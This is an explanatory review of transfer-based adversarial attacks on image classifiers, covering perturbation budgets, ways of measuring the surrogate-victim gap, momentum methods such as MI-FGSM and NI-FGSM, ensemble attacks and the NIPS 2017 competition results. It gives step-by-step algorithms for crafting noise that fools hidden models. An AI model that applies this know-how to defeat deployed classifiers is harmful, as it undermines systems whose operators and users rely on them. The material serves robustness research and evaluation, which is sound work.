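# Momentum and feature-level adversarial attacks, and the gap between attacking known and unknown models

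## Transfer attacks and how the gap is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the change is usually faint noise that leaves the photograph looking the same to a person but changes the label the model assigns. An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute such noise for almost any image. Many deployed models have private weights, however, so the attacker has to compute the noise on another model and hope it also fools the private one. In this transfer attack, the known model is called the surrogate model and the unknown model is called the victim model. Transferability is how often adversarial examples built on a surrogate also fool victims.

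*Beyond Boundaries*, a survey of transferable attacks by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), lists Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) as the first to study transfer. They found that images computed to fool one neural network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data. Papernot and colleagues (2016) then turned this finding into a practical attack by training their own surrogate models. Transfer is far from complete, and two families of methods try to increase it. Momentum methods carry the direction of earlier steps into each new step of the attack. Feature-level methods disturb the feature maps, the values that a network's intermediate layers compute from the image, instead of targeting only the final output.

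### The threat model

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the classifier. An untargeted attack looks for a nearby image x\* that the classifier assigns to any wrong label, f(x\*) ≠ y. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label. "Nearby" usually means that no colour value of any pixel moves by more than ε, the perturbation budget:

‖x\* − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Pixel values run from 0 to 255. Most work on transfer allows changes of up to ε = 16, often written 16/255, which is about 6% of the range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, sets a stricter limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen label.

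A white-box attack uses the weights and gradients of the model it targets. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel value raises the model's error. A black-box attack has no access to the target model's weights or gradients, though it may have access to its outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, classify black-box attacks by their use of these outputs. Score-based attacks submit trial images and use the numerical output for each class, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. Both use repeated queries to adjust the image. A transfer attack sends the target model nothing until the image is finished, so it gets no feedback, but it also leaves no trial queries for an operator to notice.

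Transfer attacks get no feedback from the victim, which greatly lowers their success rate. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked a defended ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, at ε = 4/255. A momentum-based transfer attack succeeded on 1.68% of images, while Square, a query attack that tries random square-shaped changes, succeeded on 16.05%. Hybrid attacks such as BASES start from several surrogates and reweight them according to the victim's responses, so they are not transfer attacks in the sense used here. Black-box attacks of all these kinds have generally lacked any guarantee of success, which *Contract And Conquer* (2026) set out to provide.

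### One step or many

Gradient attacks work on a loss function J(x, y), a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the correct label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step uphill:

x\* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss according to the gradient at the original image. This would be the best possible step if the loss rose linearly throughout the budget. In a real network the loss surface curves, so the step often raises the loss by less than the linear estimate.

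The iterative version, I-FGSM, splits the budget into N small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x\*₀ = x,  x\*ₜ₊₁ = x\*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x\*ₜ, y)),  α = ε/N

Setting α = ε/N keeps the result inside the budget without clipping. With ε = 16 and ten steps, each step moves a pixel value by 1.6. An attacker who uses larger steps clips the image back to the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common white-box test, is nearly the same loop but starts from a random point inside the budget.

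Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that I-FGSM, though better than FGSM at attacking a known model, can be worse at attacking an unknown one. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their models classified correctly and built adversarial examples on Inception-v3 with ε = 16. FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3% of the images and I-FGSM on 100%. When they tested the same adversarial examples on a related network, Inception-v4, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% and I-FGSM on 22.8%. FGSM transferred better in ten of the twelve pairs of undefended surrogate and victim models in their experiments.

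In Dong and colleagues' explanation, FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because its single step relies on a crude approximation. I-FGSM "overfits" it because the repeated small steps come to exploit weaknesses specific to that network, much as a model can memorise its training data and then do badly on new cases. In support, they found that the transfer success of I-FGSM gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues shows the same pattern with newer code and other networks. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, I-FGSM reached 99.6% on the surrogate and 36.5% on the victim VGG-16, while FGSM reached 49.2% on the surrogate and 54.6% on VGG-16.

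More iterations do not always reduce transfer. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of attacks on face recognition, found that the relative transfer of an attack named DiffPrivate was highest at 70 iterations, the setting that also gave the highest white-box success. Plain iterative attacks on image classifiers therefore tend to overfit to the surrogate, but not all iterative attacks do. Dong and colleagues' remedy, an iterative attack with momentum called MI-FGSM, kept 100% success on Inception-v3 and raised success on Inception-v4 to 48.8%.

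### The victims

Experiments on transfer use both undefended and defended victim models. The undefended models include convolutional networks, such as Inception, ResNet and VGG, which apply small learned filters across the whole image and combine the results layer by layer. They also include vision transformers, such as ViT and Swin, which cut the image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others. Defenses include adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. In the ensemble variant that Dong and colleagues attacked, some of those examples come from other models. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and returns the most common label. Purification cleans the image before classification by filtering it, compressing it or removing noise with a generative model.

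### Two definitions of the gap

Three success rates matter, all at the same budget. Let S be the success of the adversarial examples on the surrogate they came from, T the success of those same images on the victim, and W the success of a white-box attack that runs directly on the victim. Two different gaps follow:

surrogate-based gap = S − T

victim-based gap = W − T

The surrogate-based gap compares the same images on the surrogate and the victim, which shows how specific the images are to the surrogate. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, describes measuring transferability this way. Computing the gap does not require the victim's weights, so the method also works for a closed commercial service.

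The victim-based gap is the relevant one for security. Suppose a company keeps its model's weights secret and an attacker succeeds on T percent of images by transfer. If the weights leaked, the attacker could succeed on W percent. The difference, W − T, is the protection that secrecy provides. Researchers can measure this gap only on models whose weights they have, by running one attack that uses the weights and another that ignores them.

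The surrogate-based gap, S − T, equals the victim-based gap, W − T, plus S − W, which is how much easier the surrogate is to attack than the victim. On undefended networks, an iterative white-box attack succeeds nearly every time, so S and W are both close to 100% and the choice of gap hardly matters. Dong and colleagues also ran I-FGSM directly on Inception-v4, where it succeeded 99.9% of the time. The surrogate-based gap for Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 is therefore 77.2 points, and the victim-based gap is 77.1.

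A defence lowers W, so this agreement no longer holds. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using PGD at ε = 4/255 and 500 images that all the compared models classified correctly before the attack. The table shows their results alongside those of Dong and colleagues, with success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points.

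| Surrogate → victim | Attack | S | T | W | S − T | W − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | I-FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 → adversarially trained ResNet-50 | PGD, ε = 4/255 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 32.2 | 99.6 | 31.8 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 → ordinary ResNet-50 | PGD, ε = 4/255 | 32.2 | 5.6 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 94.4 |

In the middle row, adversarial training accounts for 67.8 points of the 99.6-point surrogate-based gap, and it would still protect the model after a leak. Secrecy therefore provides much less than the nearly perfect protection the gap suggests. In the bottom row, the surrogate-based gap is modest and understates the effect of secrecy, because the victim has no defence and a white-box attack would succeed on every image.

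Some authors measure the gap as a ratio instead of a difference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report T/W, the transfer success as a fraction of white-box success on the victim, which is about 1% in the middle row. *StyleAT* averages the ratio of black-box to white-box success over several victims, so a score of 1 means no gap. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a version based on loss, which divides the loss that a transferred perturbation causes on the victim by the loss that a white-box perturbation causes there. Ratios make it easier to compare victims of very different robustness, but they become erratic when W is small.

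Papers also disagree about which images to count. Dong and colleagues include only images that the models classify correctly before the attack, as do Wang, Zheng and colleagues. Djilani and colleagues count a success whenever the model's prediction differs from its prediction on the clean image. The formula in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark counts every misclassified image, so their 39.7% success rate for I-FGSM against an adversarially trained victim may include images that the victim misclassifies without any attack. These differences make absolute success rates hard to compare across papers, even at the same ε.

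### Three ways to misread the gap

When Dong and colleagues raised ε from 1 to 40, the iterative attacks soon reached 100% white-box success on Inception-v3, while transfer to ResNet-152 kept rising roughly in proportion to ε. Once white-box success reaches 100%, the gap is the share of images on which transfer fails, and an attacker can shrink it by adding more noise, without improving the method. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also object that noise of 16/255 may make a model fail by degrading the image, even where surrogate and victim share no weakness. The strongest of the seven transfer attacks they tested averaged 71.9% on three undefended victims at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255, while its success on the surrogate fell only from 99.8% to 96.4%. The surrogate-based gap grew from 27.9 points to 82.1, so a gap quoted without its ε is close to meaningless. The drop in transfer success does not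 prove their objection, since a smaller budget also leaves less room to exploit weaknesses that the models do share.

A gap can also narrow because the attack does worse on the surrogate. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, MI-FGSM fools Inception-v4 on 20 more images per hundred than FGSM does, but its surrogate-based gap is 51.2 points and FGSM's is 44.1, so ranking by the gap would make FGSM the better transfer attack. In the 2026 benchmark, FGSM's gap on VGG-16 is negative, at −5.4 points. The fooling rate, which Gu and colleagues call the most popular measure of transferability, has a related weakness because it counts only images that already fool the surrogate. An attack that fails on most images can still score well on the few where it works.

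Switching to the victim-based gap does not fix this if W comes from a weak attack. FGSM run directly on Inception-v4 succeeds on 61.0% of images, which gives it a gap of 32.8 points; measured against I-FGSM's 99.9%, the gap is 71.7. There are more extreme cases with defended victims. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran P2FA, a feature-level attack, on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it scored only 2.0% white-box and 0.6% by transfer from the ordinary ResNet-50. Measured against its own white-box rate, P2FA has a gap of 1.4 points and a transfer ratio of 30%, but PGD's result shows that an attacker with the weights could reach at least 32.2%. The sensible choice for W is the strongest white-box attack available, with the same attack used for every method under comparison. Djilani and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standardised white-box test, which succeeded on 43.84% of images against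 their defended ResNet-50. Momentum-based transfer succeeded on 1.68%, so the gap is about 42 points.

An attacker interested in one particular system learns little from an average success rate, which hides how low the rate is on the hardest victims. Wang, Ge and colleagues report an average of 52.7% over thirteen models for VMI-FGSM, a later momentum method. That average includes the surrogate, at 99.6%, and drops to 48.8% without it. Among the other twelve models, the rate is 70.8% on VGG-16, 31.9% on the vision transformer ViT and 22.9% on a victim that purifies its input with a diffusion model.

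Averaging over surrogates introduces the opposite error, making models look safer than they are. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 60 detectors of manipulated images and all 3,540 ordered surrogate-victim pairs among them. Attacks transferred better when the two models shared an architecture or training data, and a low average over mixed pairs could hide a victim's vulnerability to a particular surrogate. An attacker can choose the surrogate, so a low success rate with one arbitrary surrogate is weak evidence that a hidden model is safe.

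## Adding momentum to the iterative attack

I-FGSM computes a gradient at each step, uses its signs and then discards it. The momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of the gradients from all steps so far and moves the image along that sum. The idea comes from Boris Polyak's 1964 momentum method for numerical optimisation, which carries part of each movement into the next. This helps an optimiser get through narrow valleys and past small bumps, and engineers now routinely use the method to train neural networks. Dong and colleagues applied momentum to the attack, where the network's weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

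### The algorithm

The attack starts from the clean image, x\*₀ = x, with an empty sum, g₀ = 0. The step size is α = ε/N, as in I-FGSM. Each of the N steps then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, ∇ₓJ(x\*ₜ, y).
2. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
3. Multiply the old running sum by a decay factor μ and add the normalised gradient: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x\*ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x\*ₜ, y)‖₁
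4. Move every pixel value by α, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the sum: x\*ₜ₊₁ = x\*ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)
5. Clip any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 255. As in I-FGSM, steps of ε/N already keep the image within the budget.

I-FGSM does not need the division in step 2, because the sign discards the gradient's scale. The scale matters in a running sum, however. Dong and colleagues found that it varied from step to step, so one very large gradient could outweigh the rest. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient is close to zero while the model is confident of the correct label and grows as that confidence falls. Without normalisation, the later steps would tend to dominate the sum. Other norms would also work in place of the L1 norm.

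The decay factor μ controls how much earlier gradients contribute to each step. A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ in the current sum. With μ = 0, only the current gradient counts, and the attack is I-FGSM. With μ = 1, every gradient so far has equal weight. Values between 0 and 1 make old gradients fade, so at μ = 0.5 a gradient from three steps ago counts for one eighth as much as the current one. Above 1, old gradients outweigh new ones. If μ is large enough, the first gradient determines the sign at every step, and the N small steps add up to the single large step of FGSM. MI-FGSM therefore lies between I-FGSM and FGSM.

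### A worked example

This example uses an image with two pixel values, a budget of ε = 16, four steps of 4 and μ = 1. It assumes that the four normalised gradients are the same for both attacks. The table shows the total change to each pixel value after each step.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM, total change | Running sum g | MI-FGSM, total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (4, 4) | (0.7, 0.3) | (4, 4) |
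| 2 | (0.9, −0.1) | (8, 0) | (1.6, 0.2) | (8, 8) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | (12, 4) | (2.4, 0.4) | (12, 12) |
| 4 | (0.9, −0.1) | (16, 0) | (3.3, 0.3) | (16, 16) |

The first pixel value has a positive gradient at every step, so both attacks raise it by 16. The second has a gradient that changes sign at every step, so I-FGSM alternately raises and lowers it by 4, and after four steps it is back where it started. MI-FGSM sums the gradients, and the 0.3 from the first step outweighs the −0.1 from the second. The sum stays positive through all four steps, so the second value also rises by 16.

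In the example, momentum has made the direction of the steps steadier. Cosine similarity measures this steadiness, and is 1 for two steps in the same direction and 0 for two steps at right angles. Successive steps have a cosine similarity of 0 with I-FGSM and 1 with MI-FGSM.

MI-FGSM's perturbation is also larger in L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), at √(16² + 16²) ≈ 22.6 compared with 16 for I-FGSM. The budget allows this because it limits only the maximum change, which is 16 for both attacks. The extra size comes from a pixel value whose gradients add up to only 0.3, compared with 3.3 for the other. The sign function discards that difference, so MI-FGSM moves both values by the full amount.

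With a smaller μ of 0.3, the attack would have ended at (16, 0), like I-FGSM, because the second entry of the sum would run 0.3, −0.01, 0.197, −0.041, alternating in sign. The example also gives both attacks the same gradients at every step. In a real attack the gradient depends on the current image, so the gradients would differ once the two attacks had reached different images, after the second step.

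### One surrogate

Dong and colleagues compared the attacks on their 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. The table lists success rates in percent for adversarial examples built on Inception-v3. The last row lists the success rates of white-box I-FGSM run directly on each network.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
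| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| I-FGSM, white-box | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.6 |

Momentum more than doubled the transfer success of I-FGSM on all three victims without lowering its success on the surrogate. Measured against the last row, the victim-based gap fell from 77.1 points to 51.1 on Inception-v4, from 79.7 to 51.6 on Inception-ResNet-v2 and from 82.4 to 63.0 on ResNet-152. About two thirds or more of each gap remained.

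The other surrogates gave similar results. MI-FGSM beat both older attacks on all twelve pairs of undefended surrogate and victim, and it more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate on ten of them. The highest rate was 69.8%, from Inception-ResNet-v2 to Inception-v3. ResNet-152, the only network outside the Inception family, was the hardest victim for all three Inception surrogates. The attack did much worse against adversarially trained victims.

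MI-FGSM keeps its gain over I-FGSM on newer networks, but its lead over FGSM is smaller. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, adversarial examples built on ResNet-50 fooled seven undefended models at average rates of 19.6% for I-FGSM, 28.5% for FGSM and 34.3% for MI-FGSM. The lead over FGSM is about 6 points, compared with an average of 24 points over Dong and colleagues' twelve pairs. MI-FGSM fooled the vision transformer ViT only 14.5% of the time.

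### Decay factor and number of steps

To find how heavily earlier gradients should count, Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, again with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Success on each of the three victims rose to a peak near μ = 1 and then fell. This fits MI-FGSM's position between I-FGSM and FGSM. At μ = 2, the first of ten gradients has about half the total weight in the final sum, so the attack gains much less from the later ones than it could.

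Dong et al. tested both attacks with one to ten steps. I-FGSM's transfer success fell as the number of steps increased, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They took this as proof that momentum reduces overfitting to the surrogate.

Momentum looked less useful in a longer test. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 to attack Inception-v3 at ε = 16/255, with step counts reaching at least twenty. I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with twenty. MI-FGSM was more stable, but its success rate also declined as the number of steps grew. With ten steps it reached 36.3%, slightly less than I-FGSM with two. On this pair of models, momentum mostly made up for a decline that an attacker could have avoided by stopping I-FGSM early, though a two-step attack may be weaker on the surrogate.

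Tao and colleagues attribute the decline to the sign function. Near a maximum of the loss the gradient shrinks, but a sign step stays the same length, so the attack overshoots and oscillates. In their version, the ratio of step size to gradient size never increases, and this raised the ten-step attack's success rate on Inception-v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%. They also chose a nominal step size two to four times the usual ε/N, so the shrinking steps may not account for the whole gain.

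The exact form of the running sum seems to matter little. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) searched through combinations of momentum rules and random changes to the input, running each for 100 steps on 5,000 images at ε = 8/255. The three best combinations differed only in the momentum rule. The victim models' average accuracy under attack was 42.46% with MI-FGSM and 42.42% and 42.45% with two later variants.

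### Several surrogates at once

An attacker with several surrogate models can compute one adversarial example against all of them. Dong and colleagues compare this to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and the unknown victim as the test. More training data usually helps a model generalise, so an image that fools several surrogates should be more likely to fool another network.

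Their method averages logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. For K surrogates with logits lₖ(x) and weights wₖ that add up to 1, the combined logits are

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

The attack converts l(x) into probabilities with softmax, computes the cross-entropy loss and runs MI-FGSM on that loss. The alternatives are to average the models' probabilities or their losses.

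Dong and colleagues prefer averaging logits because logits carry finer detail about each model's output. The derivatives suggest another reason. When the attack averages losses, the derivative with respect to a surrogate's logits is near zero if that surrogate still assigns the correct label a probability near 1, so the model furthest from being fooled contributes least to the next step. Averaging logits avoids this imbalance because the loss then has the same derivative with respect to every surrogate's logits, apart from the weights wₖ.

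To test the method, they built adversarial examples on three of their four undefended networks and tried them on the fourth, the hold-out. The table gives the success rate on the hold-out, in percent, when the attack averages the logits of the other three networks. The last column gives MI-FGSM's best success rate on the same hold-out with a single surrogate.

| Hold-out victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, best single surrogate |
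|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 45.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 69.8 |
| Inception-v4 | 39.9 | 61.0 | 81.2 | 62.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 69.6 | 50.6 |

With momentum, success on the hold-out ranged from 69.6% to 87.9%, while success on the three surrogates stayed above 99%. Using three surrogates instead of the best single one added 18 to 22 points, and adding momentum to I-FGSM on the same three surrogates added 16 to 26 points. The two changes therefore helped about equally here, and their benefits largely add up. Averaging logits beat averaging probabilities by 3 to 5 points and averaging losses by 4 to 9 points.

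Averaging logits is a simple baseline that has remained hard to beat. Tao and colleagues compared it with two later methods designed for ensembles, SVRE and AdaEA. Plain MI-FGSM on averaged logits fooled Inception-v4 on 75.6% of images and Inception-ResNet-v2 on 67.0%. SVRE reached 74.6% and 65.9%, and AdaEA 72.4% and 64.7%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

MI-FGSM on averaged logits became well known through a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished images, setting ε at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch of 100, and passed the altered images to other teams' defences. An untargeted attack scored one point each time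 a defence misclassified an image, and the organisers scaled the total to run from 0 to 1.

The final round had 91 untargeted attacks and 107 defences. Dong's team, TSAIL, won the untargeted-attack track with a score of 0.782; the organisers' best baseline, FGSM, scored 0.346. The winning program attacked eight surrogates, four of them adversarially trained, using ten steps and μ = 1. It took a median of 423 seconds per batch, within the limit of 500. The team also won the targeted-attack track.

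*CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on transferable adversarial examples, attributes the victory to momentum. The scores only weakly support this. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, scored 0.777 with an iterative sign attack on seven surrogates that applied small random transformations to the image. Kurakin and colleagues' description of that attack includes no momentum term. The winner's lowest success rate against any defence was also only 13.6% of images, compared with 34.1% for Huang's attack.

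The winning score also overstates how well the attack transfers to truly unknown models. The second- and fourth-place defences were built around public adversarially trained networks that were also among TSAIL's surrogates. The attackers did not know what the defenders would submit, but they had the weights of an important part of these two defences.

### Steadier direction or larger perturbation

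Dong and colleagues explain the success of momentum mainly by the shape of the loss. Different networks learn similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small regions near an image where it alone makes mistakes. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient greedily and can get stuck in such a region, at a poor local maximum from which the image will not transfer. Momentum keeps the direction steadier, which can carry the image past the region. Dong and colleagues also briefly suggest that steady steps produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm, which may transfer better simply because it is larger.

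As evidence for the first explanation, they measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations on Inception-v3 and found it higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. This confirms that MI-FGSM's direction is steadier, but it doesn't show that I-FGSM was stuck anywhere. At μ = 1, the algorithm almost guarantees a steadier direction, because each running sum includes every gradient in the previous one.

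Nor can the measurement separate the two explanations, because steadiness and size are tied together. If N sign steps of size α have an average cosine similarity c over all pairs of steps, the root-mean-square change per pixel value (RMSE) is

RMSE = α√(N + N(N − 1)c)

For ten steps of 1.6, the RMSE is 5.1 when the steps are unrelated (c = 0) and 16 when they are identical (c = 1). With α = ε/N and unrelated steps, the RMSE is ε/√N, so more steps mean a smaller perturbation. This complicates the test of step count, because the fall in I-FGSM's transfer success could come from the smaller perturbation as well as from overfitting.

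Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, directly tested how perturbation size affects transfer. At ε = 16, perturbations had an RMSE of about 7 with PGD and about 12 with PGD plus momentum. They then compared seven optimisation rules, including plain gradient descent and momentum, on four surrogates and nine victims. When they stopped every attack at the same loss on the surrogate, momentum produced smaller perturbations than plain gradient descent and transferred less well. When they added a term to the loss that rewarded a larger L2 norm, transfer improved in every case. When they stopped every attack at an RMSE of 15, almost all the rules transferred equally well from a given surrogate.

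These results suggest that perturbation size could well explain much of the gain over I-FGSM. They are less conclusive for MI-FGSM, because Chen and colleagues' stated update rule adds the gradient without taking its sign. An RMSE of 15 is also close to the maximum of 16. If every pixel value changed by either 16 or nothing, 88% of them would have to change, which leaves the attacks little room to differ except in the signs of the changes.

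The size of the perturbation alone cannot explain why MI-FGSM beats FGSM. FGSM moves practically every pixel value by the full ε, so no perturbation within the same budget can have a noticeably larger L2 norm. Yet MI-FGSM transferred better on all twelve of Dong and colleagues' undefended pairs and on all seven undefended victims in the newer benchmark. Dong and colleagues also ran versions of the attacks that limit the L2 norm instead of the maximum change per pixel value. In these versions, the one-step attack uses the whole limit, and a ten-step attack can at most match that size, apart from any clipping to the valid pixel range. When transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, the one-step attack succeeded on 41.0% of images, the plain iterative attack on 39.9% and the momentum attack on 67.6%.

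The ensemble results also show that the direction of the perturbation matters. With one surrogate, FGSM usually transferred better than I-FGSM, as perturbation size would predict. With three surrogates, I-FGSM transferred better to every held-out model, by 26 points on Inception-v3, even though its perturbation still could not be larger than FGSM's. Using gradients from several networks had given I-FGSM a direction that also worked on networks outside the ensemble.

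MI-FGSM most likely combines an advantage from each of the older attacks. FGSM uses the full budget but relies on the gradient at a single point, while I-FGSM uses gradients from many points, but much of its movement cancels out. These experiments leave open whether momentum also steers the image away from regions peculiar to the surrogate. Later methods try to avoid such regions more directly by searching for flat maxima, points of high loss whose surroundings also have high loss.

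## Later momentum methods and the search for flat maxima

Most successors to MI-FGSM keep its running sum and its sign step, and change the gradient that goes into the sum. With dₜ for that gradient, the new sum is

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + dₜ / ‖dₜ‖₁

In MI-FGSM, dₜ = ∇J(x\*ₜ), the gradient of the loss at the current image. The formulas here omit the correct label y because it stays fixed. Each gradient requires one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate, and these passes take up most of an attack's running time. MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, while some of its successors compute 40.

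### Changes to the momentum

NI-FGSM borrows Yurii Nesterov's 1983 variant of momentum, which computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated movement is about to carry the optimiser. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the attack:

dₜ = ∇J(x\*ₜ + α · μ · gₜ)

If the momentum is about to carry the image past a maximum, the gradient at the look-ahead point already points back, so the momentum starts to change direction a step earlier. NI-FGSM still computes only one gradient per step. With Inception-v3 as surrogate and ε = 16, its success rate was 52.6% on Inception-v4, 51.4% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 41.0% on ResNet-101. When Lin and colleagues varied the number of steps from 4 to 16, NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM at equal step counts.

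As written, the formula barely moves the look-ahead point. An Inception-v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, and dividing the gradient by its L1 norm makes the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, so the average jump per input value would be less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level. Implementations usually divide by the mean absolute value instead. This leaves the sign steps of MI-FGSM unchanged and makes the jump about as large as an ordinary step, or larger once several gradients have accumulated.

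Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, doubted that the whole running sum is the best direction for looking ahead. Their PI-FGSM looks ahead using only the previous step's gradient, dₜ = ∇J(x\*ₜ + α · dₜ₋₁). For attacks built on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4 at ε = 16/255, the success rate was 44.5% with MI-FGSM, 51.9% with NI-FGSM and 60.2% with PI-FGSM, all with one gradient per step.

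GI-FGSM changes g₀, the starting value of the gradient sum. MI-FGSM starts from zero, so its first steps depend on very few gradients. GI-FGSM first runs a short trial attack of P steps with an enlarged step size. It then discards the resulting image and starts again from the clean one, with g₀ set to the sum from the trial. With five trial steps, a ten-step attack needs 15 gradients instead of ten.

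A newer proposal replaces the sign function. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, keep MI-FGSM's sum but divide each entry by a running average of its own past size:

sₜ₊₁ = β · sₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²

x\*ₜ₊₁ = x\*ₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √sₜ₊₁

Both formulas apply to each pixel value separately, and the attack clips the result to the budget. At β = 0, the square root equals |gₜ₊₁|, so dividing by it leaves only the sign, and the method becomes MI-FGSM. At larger β, a pixel value whose momentum has shrunk takes a smaller step than before. The step size αₜ also falls as the inverse square root of the step number.

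This method, AdaMI, gives a small gain. With ResNet-34 as surrogate and ε = 8/255, it raised MI-FGSM's success from 36.8% to 38.4% on Inception-v3 and from 47.2% to 51.5% on VGG-16. It still needs one gradient per step, but the running time rose from 20.9 to 23.8 seconds. Tao, Long and colleagues chose β by a grid search that took transfer success into account, so the gain on Inception-v3, 16 images in 1,000, is weak evidence that the method helps. Adding the same rescaling to VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and PGN, stronger attacks described below, raised success on Inception-v3 by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

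They also prove that AdaMI converges when the loss is concave, which sign steps do not guarantee. A classifier's loss is not concave in general, though they argue that it may be roughly concave within a small perturbation budget. The proof also covers only the surrogate's loss, and reaching a higher loss on the surrogate does not ensure transfer, as I-FGSM's failures on unknown models show.

### Averaging over nearby images

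Xiaosen Wang and Kun He's VMI-FGSM (2021) corrects the current gradient with information from randomly chosen neighbours:

dₜ = ∇J(x\*ₜ) + vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(x\*ₜ + rᵢ) − ∇J(x\*ₜ)

Each rᵢ is uniform random noise, usually up to 1.5ε per pixel value. The correction v starts at zero. It is the difference between the average gradient around the image and the gradient at the image, and the attack applies it one step later. If the gradient changes little from one step to the next, dₜ is close to the neighbourhood average. With the usual N = 20, each step requires computing 21 gradients.

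The average gradient over random neighbours estimates the gradient of the average loss over the neighbourhood. Averaging therefore has the same effect as climbing a blurred version of the loss surface, on which narrow peaks and small bumps largely disappear. If these features are specific to the surrogate, the blurred surface should resemble the victim model's more closely.

EMI-FGSM, from Wang, Lin and colleagues' paper, samples along a line instead:

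dₜ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(x\*ₜ + cᵢ · dₜ₋₁)

The coefficients cᵢ are evenly spaced between −7 and 7, so the points lie ahead of and behind the current image along the previous averaged gradient. With N = 11, or 11 gradients per step, EMI-FGSM reached 72.7% on Inception-v4, compared with 60.2% for PI-FGSM. Transfer rose quickly as N grew to 11 and only slightly after that. Wang, Lin and colleagues got similar results whether they spaced the points evenly (74.4%), drew them uniformly at random (74.7%) or drew them from a Gaussian (73.0%).

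They also tested other directions. Attacks that sampled points along the accumulated momentum transferred considerably less well, and so did attacks that sampled points at random, at least against undefended models. The comparison is unfair to random sampling because the random points differed from the image by at most one step, or 1.6 per pixel value. VMI-FGSM samples points up to 24 away, and later work found that even larger distances worked better.

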